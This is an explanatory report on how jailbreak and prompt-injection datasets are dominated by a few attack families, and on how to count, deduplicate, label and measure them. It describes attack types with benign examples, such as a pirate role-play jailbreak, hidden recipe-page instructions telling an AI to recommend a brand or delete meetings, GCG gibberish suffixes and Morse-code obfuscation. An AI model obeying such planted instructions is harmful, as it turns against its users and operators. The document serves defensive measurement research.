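# How one dominant attack family skews AI security datasets and defense priorities

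## What attack datasets contain and what it means for one family to dominate

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots and software agents, responds to text with text, so anyone who can get text to the model can try to make it misbehave. For several years, researchers, companies and hobbyists have collected these attacks in datasets called attack corpora. Some corpora contain the attack texts themselves, while others contain records about attacks, such as a list of the methods that research papers describe. The largest public corpora have hundreds of thousands of entries, but most entries belong to a few kinds of attack, and many other kinds barely appear. Whether this imbalance is a problem depends on what counts as a kind of attack and how people use the corpus.

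### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building weapons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out what it would normally refuse. For example, a user might ask the model to play a pirate with no rules, hoping that the pirate will answer a question the model has just declined.

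Prompt injection targets the instructions given by an application or its user. Most products give the model a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the company that runs the product. It might tell the model to translate whatever the user types into French and do nothing else. The model receives this prompt in one stream of text with the user's message and often some outside material, such as a web page or an email. Models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data in that stream. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, for instance someone who types a request into the translation tool and gets it to write computer code. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides text in data that the model will read. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling any AI that summarizes it to recommend a certain brand of kettle. NIST (2025), the US standards agency,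 notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

Jailbreaks and injections overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an assistant that reveals a company's pricing algorithm to a customer has broken its operator's instructions, but the same disclosure could be fine in an internal audit. Instructions for a bioweapon, by contrast, are off limits in every setting. A model that refuses the bioweapon request may still reveal the algorithm, so resistance to jailbreaks does not imply resistance to injection.

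Sources differ on how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. NIST treats the jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, but also describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt. These differences affect how attacks are counted. Damianakis and Psounis included the Agent-SafetyBench dataset in their collection of injections, then found that 20 of its 24 templates were jailbreaks by their own definition.

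### Testing and filtering

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. A bank's staff might try to get the bank's chatbot to recommend a rival bank. If 5 of their 50 attempts work, the attack success rate is 10%. A different set of 50 attempts on the same chatbot could easily give 2% or 60%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate means little until the testers state what counts as success, which harmful requests they sampled from, and under what conditions the attackers worked.

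A guardrail is a separate filter that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. It might block the pirate prompt and show the user an apology. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these filters, counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Judging a guardrail requires both rates, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. In one false positive described in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), a widely used guardrail classified the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack, apparently because of the word "ignore".

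### How an imbalance could spread

People study attack datasets and use them to evaluate and train defenses. To study attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into PICorpus, a searchable collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Maple and colleagues tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first written plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and the share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to 19%. Li and Liu pooled 20 open datasets to train a guardrail.

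If people study some types of attack more than others, their benchmarks can end up with the same imbalance. Maple and colleagues draw their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and deliberately invent none. That is a reasonable policy for a benchmark, but it means that a type of attack few people have written up is unlikely to be included. The mix of attacks then affects the score. Suppose a guardrail catches all 90 test attacks of one type and misses all ten of another. Its detection rate is 90%, and a developer who looks only at that figure has no reason to look for the type it misses.

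Training on imbalanced data could skew the defense itself. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) warned that many examples in one popular category of attack open with nearly the same phrase, so a classifier might learn to detect the phrase instead of the attack. Li and Liu found a similar problem when they tested open-source guardrails on 339 harmless sentences they had written with words common in injections. The guardrails classified fewer than 60% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

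Newer results look much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several guardrails flagged few or none of the same harmless sentences, although Granite flagged 10.62% of those with three trigger words. But a filter can pass this test simply by rarely flagging anything as an injection. Llama Guard 3 did well on the harmless sentences in both 2024 and 2026, but Li and Liu found it mediocre at catching actual attacks.

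### Four ways to sort the same attack

An attack family is a group of attacks that share some feature. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish four features that people use to group attacks, often without saying which one they are using.

The goal is what the attacker wants: forbidden content, stolen data, control of an agent's tools, or a service that stops working. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, either directly or through something like an email or web page, and in one message or over a long conversation. The search method is how somebody found the attack. People write some attacks by hand, other language models produce and revise some, and optimization algorithms find others. Construction is how the text is built to influence the model, apart from what it asks for.

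Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six construction classes, one for each part of a text that an attacker can change without changing the request. The examples below all use the same harmless request, for the model to answer in French.

| Construction class | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | a bare command to answer in French |
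| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | the command laid out like a notice from the operator |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is | the command in Morse code |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | a claim that the user's boss wants French |
| Scenario framing | the situation | a game in which the model plays a Paris waiter |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | a demand that the reply open with a set French greeting |

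One text can belong to several classes at once. A Morse-code message that also invokes the boss is both obfuscation and social engineering.

A single attack can be classified by its goal, construction, delivery and search method. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is an algorithm that uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that pushes the model into starting its answer with a yes. When a user pastes a forbidden question into a chatbot, followed by one of these strings, the goal is a jailbreak, the delivery is direct, and the search method is gradient-based. The construction is mainly obfuscation, because PIAtlas puts meaningless strings in that class. If the attacker instead hides the string in an email, along with a request that an AI assistant forward the inbox, the goal and delivery change but the construction and search method do not.

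Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) ran into this when they catalogued the attacks in 932 research papers for *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They list GCG as a method for generating attacks, and separately list its product as a way of bypassing safety training through obfuscation.

### The dominant family depends on the feature

Which attack family dominates depends on how attacks are grouped. Jailbreaking is by far the most common goal in the research literature, and Iyer and colleagues found it in 712 of their 932 papers. GCG is the named method that papers refer to most often, appearing in 376 papers under 29 different names. Among injection templates, the most common construction is instruction manipulation, which Damianakis and Psounis found in about 99% of the templates they took from benchmarks.

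The share of templates labeled instruction manipulation is near 100% largely because of how the class is defined. Every injection tells the model to do something, and the labeling rules assign this class to any text that fits no other. The number of templates that contain only instruction manipulation and the rarity of the other five classes are more informative.

Which family dominates also depends on the corpus. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes a jailbreak red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the dialogues used impersonation or fictional scenarios. The nearest PIAtlas class, scenario framing, appears in only about 14% of the benchmark injection templates. Role-play would top the list for a defender who read only about the challenge but rank much lower for one who read only the injection benchmarks. A claim that one family dominates AI security data is therefore incomplete unless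 it specifies both the feature and the corpus.

Existing labels are not much help because many mix different features. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes and found that 709 did not describe how an attack is constructed. Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the harm an attacker wants from the technique used to achieve it, so they can test any technique with any harm.

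### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about skewed corpora tend to run together three claims:

- The corpus is uneven, meaning that some families have many more entries than others.
- The corpus is unlike the attacks that deployed systems actually face.
- The difference makes defenses worse than they would otherwise be.

A dataset can be uneven and still be representative of real attacks. If nine in ten real attacks used pirate role-play, a dataset with the same proportion would be representative, while one with equal shares of every attack family would not. An unrepresentative dataset might still do no damage if a detector trained on pirate role-play also caught attacks written in Morse code.

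Counting the attacks in a dataset is enough to show that they are unevenly distributed, provided the counter states which feature is used to group them. The counts don't measure how dangerous the attacks are. Damianakis and Psounis say this about their own figures, explaining that the frequency of a class reflects what dataset makers chose to generate.

A count also does not establish that a common attack family causes rarer attacks to get less testing, training data or defense effort. This effect, called crowding out, requires a limited resource that the families compete for, such as space in a benchmark or a red-teaming budget. The MLCommons benchmark implemented twelve attacks, so an extra role-play attack in that set would have replaced another attack. Research as a whole is less clearly limited. Iyer and colleagues found that the number of distinct attacks grew for all four of their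 attacker goals between late 2023 and early 2026, while the share aimed at bypassing safety training fell from 92% to 74%. This does not look like crowding out, although the rarer goals might have grown even faster if bypassing safety training had been less popular.

It is harder to establish whether a corpus resembles real attacks, because the evidence has to come from outside the corpus and outside records have their own biases. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in the latest list of LLM application risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks. Prompt injection would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database.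 That is plausible, but a low incident count could also mean that the attack is rare.

Rawat and colleagues say that attacks in practice are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, while Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation to be far more common in LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant, than in benchmark templates. Both could easily be right, because attackers have little reason to disguise a request until a filter blocks the plain version. If so, there is no single population of real attacks for a corpus to match, and anyone who calls a corpus unrealistic should say which systems and attackers they mean.

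Testing whether datasets dominated by one attack family lead to worse defenses requires an experiment. Wang and colleagues note that early guardrails that block improbable-looking text work only against attacks like GCG's, which contain unreadable strings. This shows that the filters are narrow, but not that a more varied dataset would have led anyone to build a better one at the time.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, comes closer. He trained attack detectors on a pool of public datasets and measured them with AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One detector scored 0.996 on held-out examples from the datasets it had trained on, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training entirely. The detectors had partly learned the style of each dataset, such as the formatting of a particular email archive. So a fault in the data can inflate a detector's scores and affect what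 it learns. But this particular fault would remain even if every attack family had an equal share of the data. To show that a dominant family causes the damage, an experimenter would have to change that family's share of the training data, hold the rest as constant as possible, and see whether the detector gets better or worse at catching rare families.

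## How to count attack families in a dataset

Before anyone can say that role-play makes up 40% of a jailbreak collection, somebody has to decide what counts as one entry, which entries are copies, and which family each entry belongs to. Any of these decisions can move the figure by tens of percentage points. An auditor should work in roughly this order:

1. Fix the feature that defines a family, such as the goal or the construction.
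2. Choose the unit: raw records, templates, distinct techniques, mentions or papers.
3. Remove exact copies, then near-copies.
4. Separate each attack template from the request it carries, and remove copies again.
5. Write labeling rules that let one entry belong to several families.
6. Label the entries.
7. Have people label a sample without seeing the first set of labels, and compare the two.
8. Report each share with an interval that allows for labeling errors.

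Mixing two ways of sorting attacks at the first step can hide a dominant family. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into five categories, roughly by what the attacker wants, and keep a sixth for methods of generating attacks. Jailbreaking accounts for 78% of the mentions in the first five categories, but its share would fall to 47% if all six were in one chart.

### Choosing the unit

Rows are the easiest unit to count in a dataset, but often the most misleading. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) made up to a million jailbreak examples to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They placed requests inside 261 wrappers (257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings), which gives about 3,800 examples per wrapper. Their injection set is just as large and uses 65 wrappers. Counting rows made sense for them because they wanted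 to know how a probe improves with more examples. But someone who wants to know how many ways of jailbreaking a model the dataset contains should start from the 261 wrappers.

Wu and Wei paired each harmful request with a harmless counterpart, so half the requests in those wrappers are harmless. An auditor would therefore count half the rows as attacks when grouping by goal, but might count all of them when grouping by template.

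Machine-generated datasets often grow by combining attack strategies with starting requests. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) presents a dataset of 114,000 jailbreaks that apply 912 strategies to 125 starting requests (912 × 125 = 114,000). Adding another 125 requests would double the size of the dataset but leave the number of strategies at 912.

Records about attacks have the same problem. In Iyer and colleagues' data, a mention is one attack named in one paper, and the 6,366 mentions cover 2,521 distinct attacks. Mentions measure attention, since an attack widely used for comparison can have hundreds of them, so the number of distinct attacks is a better measure of variety. The gap is even wider for incidents. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database describe only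 1,366 incidents, so counting reports would partly measure press coverage.

The unit of counting can change a conclusion. Iyer and colleagues report a novelty rate of 34.3% for service disruption (attacks that slow a system or run up its costs) and 21.9% for jailbreaking, and infer that service disruption, the less-studied category, is expanding rapidly. They divide the number of novel attacks by the number of mentions. Jailbreaks average 2.1 mentions each and service disruption attacks average 1.3, so dividing by mentions lowers the jailbreak rate more. Dividing by distinct attacks instead gives about 45% for service disruption and 47% for jailbreaking, which nearly eliminates the difference.

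Red teams face a similar choice when they count successes. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, points out that a high success rate can come from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. It therefore also counts distinct combinations of consequence, injection method and environment. In one comparison, the version with the higher success rate found fewer than a third as many combinations as the other.

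### Removing copies and separating templates

Exact duplicates are common enough to change which source dominates a corpus. To build PICorpus, Damianakis and Psounis started with 868,374 records and removed 423,876 exact duplicates. One family of files, TaskTracker, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions, which took it from 37% of the raw records to less than 1% of the corpus.

When several sources contain the same text, the auditor should list all of them on the one record kept after deduplication. Otherwise the text counts only toward the source processed first, and the others look smaller than they are. Of the 4,663 templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from benchmarks, 556 appear in more than one dataset.

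Their comparison was exact to the byte, so an extra space was enough for a copy to survive. Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity:

- *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. A technique called MinHash-LSH finds likely matches without comparing every pair. The stated reason for this step is that slightly modified templates could give some sources or jailbreak styles too much weight.
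- *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and drops prompts that score above 0.7 against another prompt about the same kind of harm and task.

No similarity threshold is right for every corpus. Two prompts with the same long role-play story look like near-copies even when their requests differ, but two with the same one-line template don't if their requests are long and different. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by separating each prompt's template from its payload, the words that state the request. The auditor then counts "Pretend you are a pirate and tell me X" once, whatever X is.

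Damianakis and Psounis did this wherever they could identify a reusable template, and obtained 63,529 distinct templates. Even then, 58,866 (93%) came from the LLMail-Inject competition, where contestants submitted many small variations on their own attacks. Damianakis and Psounis left the competition out of their benchmark counts because its near-duplicates would have dominated the frequencies. Reporting such a source separately is usually safer than using a similarity threshold to shrink it to a reasonable size.

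### Allowing several labels

Assigning each attack to only one family hides the families that usually appear with others. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each attack method every label that applies.

The labeling rules should also specify the order of the tests. PIAtlas annotators decode hidden text first, because they cannot judge the rest of an instruction until they can read it. They check for instruction manipulation, the default class, last.

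When records have several labels, the percentages of records in each family can add up to more than 100%. Suppose all ten attacks in a small dataset use instruction manipulation and five of them also use obfuscation. Instruction manipulation appears in 100% of the records and obfuscation in 50%. If the auditor counts labels instead, the shares are 67% and 33%. If each attack counts once, split equally among its labels, the shares are 75% and 25%. All three methods are defensible, but the auditor has to state which one the report uses.

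### Two labeling pipelines and their checks

Most large counts now use a language model to label attacks. Iyer and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack named in the papers they studied. They then merged different names for the same attack using more than 50 hand-made groups of variants, along with rules to stop a broad term like "gradient-based" from absorbing GCG. Finally, they assigned each attack to one of 507 leaves, the most specific categories in their taxonomy. About 5% of the assignments were made by matching names, and the model made the rest.

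Two experts reviewed 200 of the model's assignments and judged 92.0% correct, with a 95% interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong top-level category, so the totals for those categories are more reliable than the individual assignments. Accuracy is less certain for small categories. The sample had only 15 information disclosure attacks, and the model classified 11 of them correctly. The 95% interval for that category is 48% to 89%, using the same formula (Wilson's, which works reasonably well for small samples).

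The 92% also depends on how strict the reviewer is. On 115 attacks that both experts labeled independently, one accepted 92% of the model's labels and the other 72%. They disagreed mostly because the second expert wanted a more specific leaf. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks, and the same cell for 86.1% on a coarser grid of 24 target-technique combinations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for leaves and 0.84 for cells.

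A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabeled the 200 attacks, and its labels showed the same pattern. It agreed with Gemini on the broad target, one of four, for 94.5% of attacks, on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63.0%. A claim about broad families can therefore hold despite labeling noise that would make a claim about one leaf unreliable.

None of these checks can reveal attacks the model never extracted. To find those, an expert read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. The pipeline had extracted 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, and some were described in the same paragraph and at the same length as famous ones it caught. These misses are a bigger concern than the recall figure suggests because they all make well-known attacks look more dominant.

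Damianakis and Psounis labeled attack texts instead of papers. Claude Opus 5.5 read 8,663 templates, chose every technique that applied from a list of 34, and quoted the words that justified each choice. Damianakis and Psounis gave the model one template per call because it found slightly fewer techniques in a trial with batches of four or eight. More than 99.5% of the quotes appeared word for word in the template, so a reader can check a label without trusting the model.

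The first author then labeled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or the source of each template. The comparison used micro-F1, which pools all the labels and combines two rates: the share of the model's labels that the human also gave, and the share of the human's labels that the model also gave. The score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for techniques, but the model and the human gave exactly the same set of techniques to only 56% of the templates. Only one person did the human labeling, and that person had helped design the taxonomy, so the test cannot show whether two independent readers would agree.

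A model with a high score can still give a biased estimate of an attack family's share if its errors mostly go in one direction. The model rarely missed social engineering but sometimes labeled it where the human did not. Damianakis and Psounis corrected for this by adding the average difference between human and model labels, weighted to match the full dataset, to the model's estimate. In the LLMail-Inject sample, the estimated share of templates with social engineering fell from 66.6% to 59.3%, with a 95% interval of 53.9% to 64.0%. The original estimate lies outside this interval, even though the model's overall score was 0.97.

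### The effective number of families

Once each family's share of the dataset is settled, a single figure for how concentrated the shares are is useful. The number of families is a poor choice because it ignores their sizes. *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2020) calls the number of categories "richness" and the spread of items across them "evenness". A dataset with one family at 96% and four at 1% each has the same richness as one with five equal families.

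The effective number of families takes both into account. If family *i* has share *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

effective number = 1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *p<sub>k</sub>*²)

The sum of squares is the probability that two randomly chosen items belong to the same family, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. With five equal families, this probability is 1/5 and the effective number is 5. With one family at 96% and four at 1% each, the effective number is about 1.1. Ecologists use the same measure for species, and *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) explains it as the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity.

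The calculation for Iyer and colleagues' five categories looks like this:

| Category | Mentions | Distinct attacks | Taxonomy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 (78%) | 1,350 (72%) | 316 (73%) |
| Prompt injection | 472 (13%) | 267 (14%) | 47 (11%) |
| Information disclosure | 101 (3%) | 84 (5%) | 35 (8%) |
| Decoding manipulation | 82 (2%) | 62 (3%) | 6 (1%) |
| Service disruption | 134 (4%) | 103 (6%) | 26 (6%) |
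| **Effective number** | **1.6** | **1.8** | **1.8** |

For mentions, the squared shares add up to 0.634, and 1/0.634 is about 1.6. Although the literature nominally has five categories, it is about as concentrated as if it had 1.6 equally popular ones. Counting distinct attacks gives a number slightly higher than 1.6 because each famous jailbreak counts only once, however often it is mentioned.

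Leaves are a poor unit for counting attacks because they partly reflect how finely the taxonomy's designers split each category, although they give nearly the same answer here. Information disclosure has 35 leaves for 84 attacks, while decoding manipulation, which interferes with how a model generates its output, has 6 leaves for 62. Information disclosure therefore looks almost six times as large when counted by leaves, but is only about a third larger when counted by distinct attacks. Of the 507 leaves in the full taxonomy, 106 contain no attack from the papers because the designers added them as placeholders. Another leaf, for altered images, holds 126 attacks. Iyer and colleagues suggest splitting it into four, which would give jailbreaking three more leaves without adding any attacks.

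Many papers report the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the same sum of squares. It contains the same information but is harder to interpret. *ASPIRE* reports values of 0.736 and 0.475 for the range of consequences its system achieved with two attacker models. The corresponding effective numbers are 3.8 and 1.9, so the variety halved, although the index fell by only about a third.

The effective number's main weakness is that rare families barely affect it. *Quantitative Perspectives on Fifty Years* (2017), a study of a history of biology journal, notes the same weakness in the index from which the effective number is derived. If decoding manipulation were removed from the table above, the effective number for mentions would fall only from 1.58 to 1.51. A version based on Shannon entropy gives rare families more weight. For the five categories, it gives values of 2.1 for mentions and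 2.5 for distinct attacks. Neither version shows whether a particular family is missing, so the raw count for every family belongs next to the summary figure.

### Estimating what the sample missed

A dataset may also lack some techniques entirely. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. I. J. Good published it in 1953 after working on the problem with Alan Turing, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

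Suppose a company collects 200 independent attacks on its chatbot and finds 30 techniques, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attack uses a technique not on the list is 12/200, or 6%, which is about one attack in 17. If the company set aside one record at random, there would be a 6% chance that its technique appeared nowhere in the other 199, and the next attack should be new at about the same rate. The method's average error shrinks in proportion to the sample size, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), but an estimate from 200 attacks could still be off by a few points.

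The 6% is a share of attacks, so it is little help in estimating how many techniques are missing. It could consist of three techniques at 2% each or sixty at 0.1% each.

The estimate also assumes that the records are independent draws from one unchanging source, a condition stated in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011). Public attack datasets rarely meet it. If someone copies every record in the company's file once, no technique appears exactly once, and the estimate drops from 6% to zero. Machine generation has the same effect. *The Art of the Jailbreak* applies each of its 912 strategies to 125 requests, so a naive calculation would give zero, implying that no jailbreak strategies remain to be found. Removing copies helps with duplicated records but not with machine-generated ones, because the dataset's designers chose how often each strategy appears.

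Even a sound estimate applies only to future attacks from the same source. For example, a year of attacks by bored customers is weak evidence of what a professional thief would try.

### Which way the errors push

A counting error can make the largest family look bigger or smaller than it is. Analysts can often work out which, even when they don't know by how much.

| Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
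| One attack under several names | Too many distinct attacks in that family; Good–Turing estimate too high |
| Catch-all labels | Too few distinct techniques; Good–Turing estimate too low |
| Copies and near-copies | Share too high for whichever family people copy most; Good–Turing estimate too low |
| Missed lesser-known attacks | Well-known families too large; effective number usually too low |
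| One label per attack | Shares too low for families that usually accompany another |
| Jailbreaks filed as injections | Injection share too high, jailbreak share too low |
| Direct injections filed as jailbreaks | Jailbreak share too high, injection share too low |

Iyer and colleagues merged 29 names for GCG into one attack, since counting each name separately would have added 28 spurious attacks. Catch-all labels distort the shares of broad families less than duplicate names do. Sixty leaf categories in the taxonomy hold ten or more attacks each, but splitting the six largest would mostly move attacks around within the same broad target.

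One dataset can cause several counting errors. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a public dataset with "prompt injection" in its name that contains only jailbreaks, 199 in total, of which 129 are paraphrases of the other 70. They also list a supposedly cleaned injection dataset that repackages HackAPrompt, a collection of about 602,000 competition entries, so pooling the two would count entries from the same contest twice.

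Misfiled jailbreaks can also make a source look more varied than it is. Damianakis and Psounis found templates from all six construction classes in Agent-SafetyBench, but the four templates that are not jailbreaks use only instruction manipulation.

The opposite mistake affects the table of five categories above. Iyer and colleagues reserve prompt injection for attacks that arrive through outside data, so a user's typed instruction to override the system prompt counts as jailbreaking. Many of these attacks would be direct injections under Damianakis and Psounis's definitions. The jailbreaking category has 27 leaves for this kind of instruction hijacking. Moving them to prompt injection would cut jailbreaking from 73% to 67% of leaves and raise prompt injection from 11% to 17%. Leaves are a crude unit for this purpose, but the shift toward prompt injection is clear, and jailbreaking would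 still be by far the largest category.

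## How concentrated the research literature and its benchmarks are

The largest count of attacks in research papers comes from Iyer and colleagues, whose category totals appeared in the previous section. They drew their 932 papers from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database, a public index of vulnerabilities. They included only attacks on a model in use, excluding another 414 types that tamper with training. They also placed the 507 leaves of their taxonomy on a grid of four attacker targets by six techniques and checked which cells the public benchmarks cover.

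### How the grid works

The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist software engineers use that covers six types of threat. In a safety bypass, the model produces text it should refuse to write. In tool hijacking, it takes an action it shouldn't, such as deleting a file. Information exfiltration means leaking private data, and service disruption means making the system slow, expensive or useless. The first two rows differ in whether the model writes or acts, so writing malware is a safety bypass and running it is tool hijacking.

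Each column stands for the defense that an attack gets around:

- **Instructional:** the priority of the operator's instructions over the user's.
- **Persuasion:** safety training, which a false pretext or a story might defeat.
- **Obfuscation:** filters that have to be able to read the text.
- **Cross-modal:** safety measures that work on text but not on images or sound.
- **Indirect injection:** the boundary between instructions and outside data.
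- **Model internals:** protections in the model's own machinery, which an attacker might defeat by altering its internal activations.

Suppose someone hides a line in a recipe page telling any AI assistant to delete tomorrow's meetings. The attack succeeds when the assistant deletes them, so the row, which records the target, is tool hijacking. A model that perfectly separated outside data from its user's instructions would ignore the line, so the column, which records the technique, is indirect injection. If the line asked the assistant to send the calendar to a stranger, the row would change to information exfiltration. If the line were in Morse code, the column would be debatable, because the attack would get past two defenses and the grid allows only one cell. Technique is also the less reliable label in practice. Gemini and Claude chose different cells in 39 cases, and in 28 of those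 they differed only on the technique.

The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. Bold marks the cells that Iyer and colleagues credit to at least one benchmark.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 | 68 |
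| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

### One main target, many techniques

Safety bypass accounts for 74% of the leaves and 84% of the mentions. The share of mentions is higher than the 78% for jailbreaking in the previous section because the grid also includes methods of generating attacks, such as GCG, and most mentions of those are in the safety bypass row.

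Leaves are spread much more evenly across techniques than across attackers' targets. Obfuscation, the largest technique, has 26% of the leaves, while persuasion has 24% and instructional attacks have 22%. The effective number is 1.7 for the four targets and 5.0 for the six techniques. Leaves are a crude unit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most of that variety is in jailbreaks, however. The safety bypass row contains 87% to 95% of the leaves in each of the persuasion, obfuscation and cross-modal columns. The taxonomy has 125 leaves for disguising a request for forbidden content and only two for disguising an instruction that hijacks a tool. The one-cell rule explains some of this, since a disguised instruction inside a web page may count as indirect injection. But a cipher can hide either one, and Damianakis and Psounis found plenty of obfuscation when people attacked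 a defended email assistant. The small number of leaves is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't disguise tool instructions.

Safety bypass has become less dominant. Its share of distinct attacks fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16% and exfiltration and service disruption together rose from about 3% to about 10%. The late 2023 figures are uncertain because they come from 42 papers, compared with 259 for early 2026. Labeling errors are less likely to explain the trend, since the two models' labels for the target rarely differed and there is no obvious reason for the differences to shift in one direction over time.

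### What 25% and 80% coverage mean

Iyer and colleagues audited three main benchmarks. HarmBench combines 18 attack methods with 510 harmful behaviors. It covers four cells in the safety bypass row, although only three of its methods are instructional and only two are cross-modal. InjecAgent and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) place malicious instructions in data that an agent's tools return, and cover the indirect injection cells for tool hijacking and exfiltration.

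That makes six of 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly leaves four, or 17%. Iyer and colleagues also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. These three benchmarks added no cells, because they all test jailbreaks that use obfuscation or persuasion.

The same six cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, so coverage weighted by leaves is about 80%, or 55% without the two partial cells. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, arguing that weighting by leaves confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. They are right that 80% would be a poor measure of safety. It also overstates the share of known attacks that have been tested, because it counts all 125 leaves in the obfuscation cell as covered when HarmBench ran about ten methods there. The figure does show that benchmark designers and attack researchers have mostly worked on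 the same problems.

But the 25% doesn't measure the importance of threats either, because it gives every cell equal weight, including five with no leaves. One of those five, exfiltration through indirect injection, is among the six covered cells. InjecAgent has 544 test cases for this attack type, which the taxonomy lists as absent from the literature, so the leaf count for a single cell can be badly wrong.

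The percentage also depends on how the designers defined the categories. If they had sorted attacks only by target, the benchmarks would cover three of four rows, or 75%. Sorting only by technique would give five of six columns, or 83%. Splitting rows or columns further can raise the coverage, although Iyer and colleagues say it can only lower it. If safety bypass were split into two types of harm and HarmBench tested both with the same techniques, the benchmarks would cover ten of 30 cells, or 33%.

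The choice of rows is also debatable. Iyer and colleagues dropped two of the six STRIDE threats, spoofing and repudiation (denying having done something), because they consider them inapplicable to attacks on a model in use. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, interprets all six for LLMs. With six rows, the same benchmarks would cover six of 36 cells, or 17%, if none of their tests belonged in the two added rows.

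The benchmarks leave the entire service disruption row and the entire model internals column empty, and this would hold however the grid were redrawn. A developer choosing tests can use this finding without assuming that all cells matter equally.

### Problems with the audit

The first problem is that the papers come from Promptfoo's database, which has no published formal criteria for including a paper. Iyer and colleagues therefore checked it against an independent survey of attacks on AI agents. The database contained only eight of the 26 papers cited in the survey that fell within the database's scope, or 31%. With so few papers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 17% to 50%.

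Iyer and colleagues reply that every technique in the 18 missing papers still appears in their taxonomy, because other papers in the database cite it. This is a good defense of the list of attacks, but it doesn't show that each category's share of mentions is accurate. They also argue that any bias in the database would make the rarer categories even more neglected than they report, which would be true if the database favored popular attacks. But the missing papers come from a survey about agents, so the database may undercount tool hijacking in particular. In that case, safety bypass would have less than 84% of the mentions in the wider literature.

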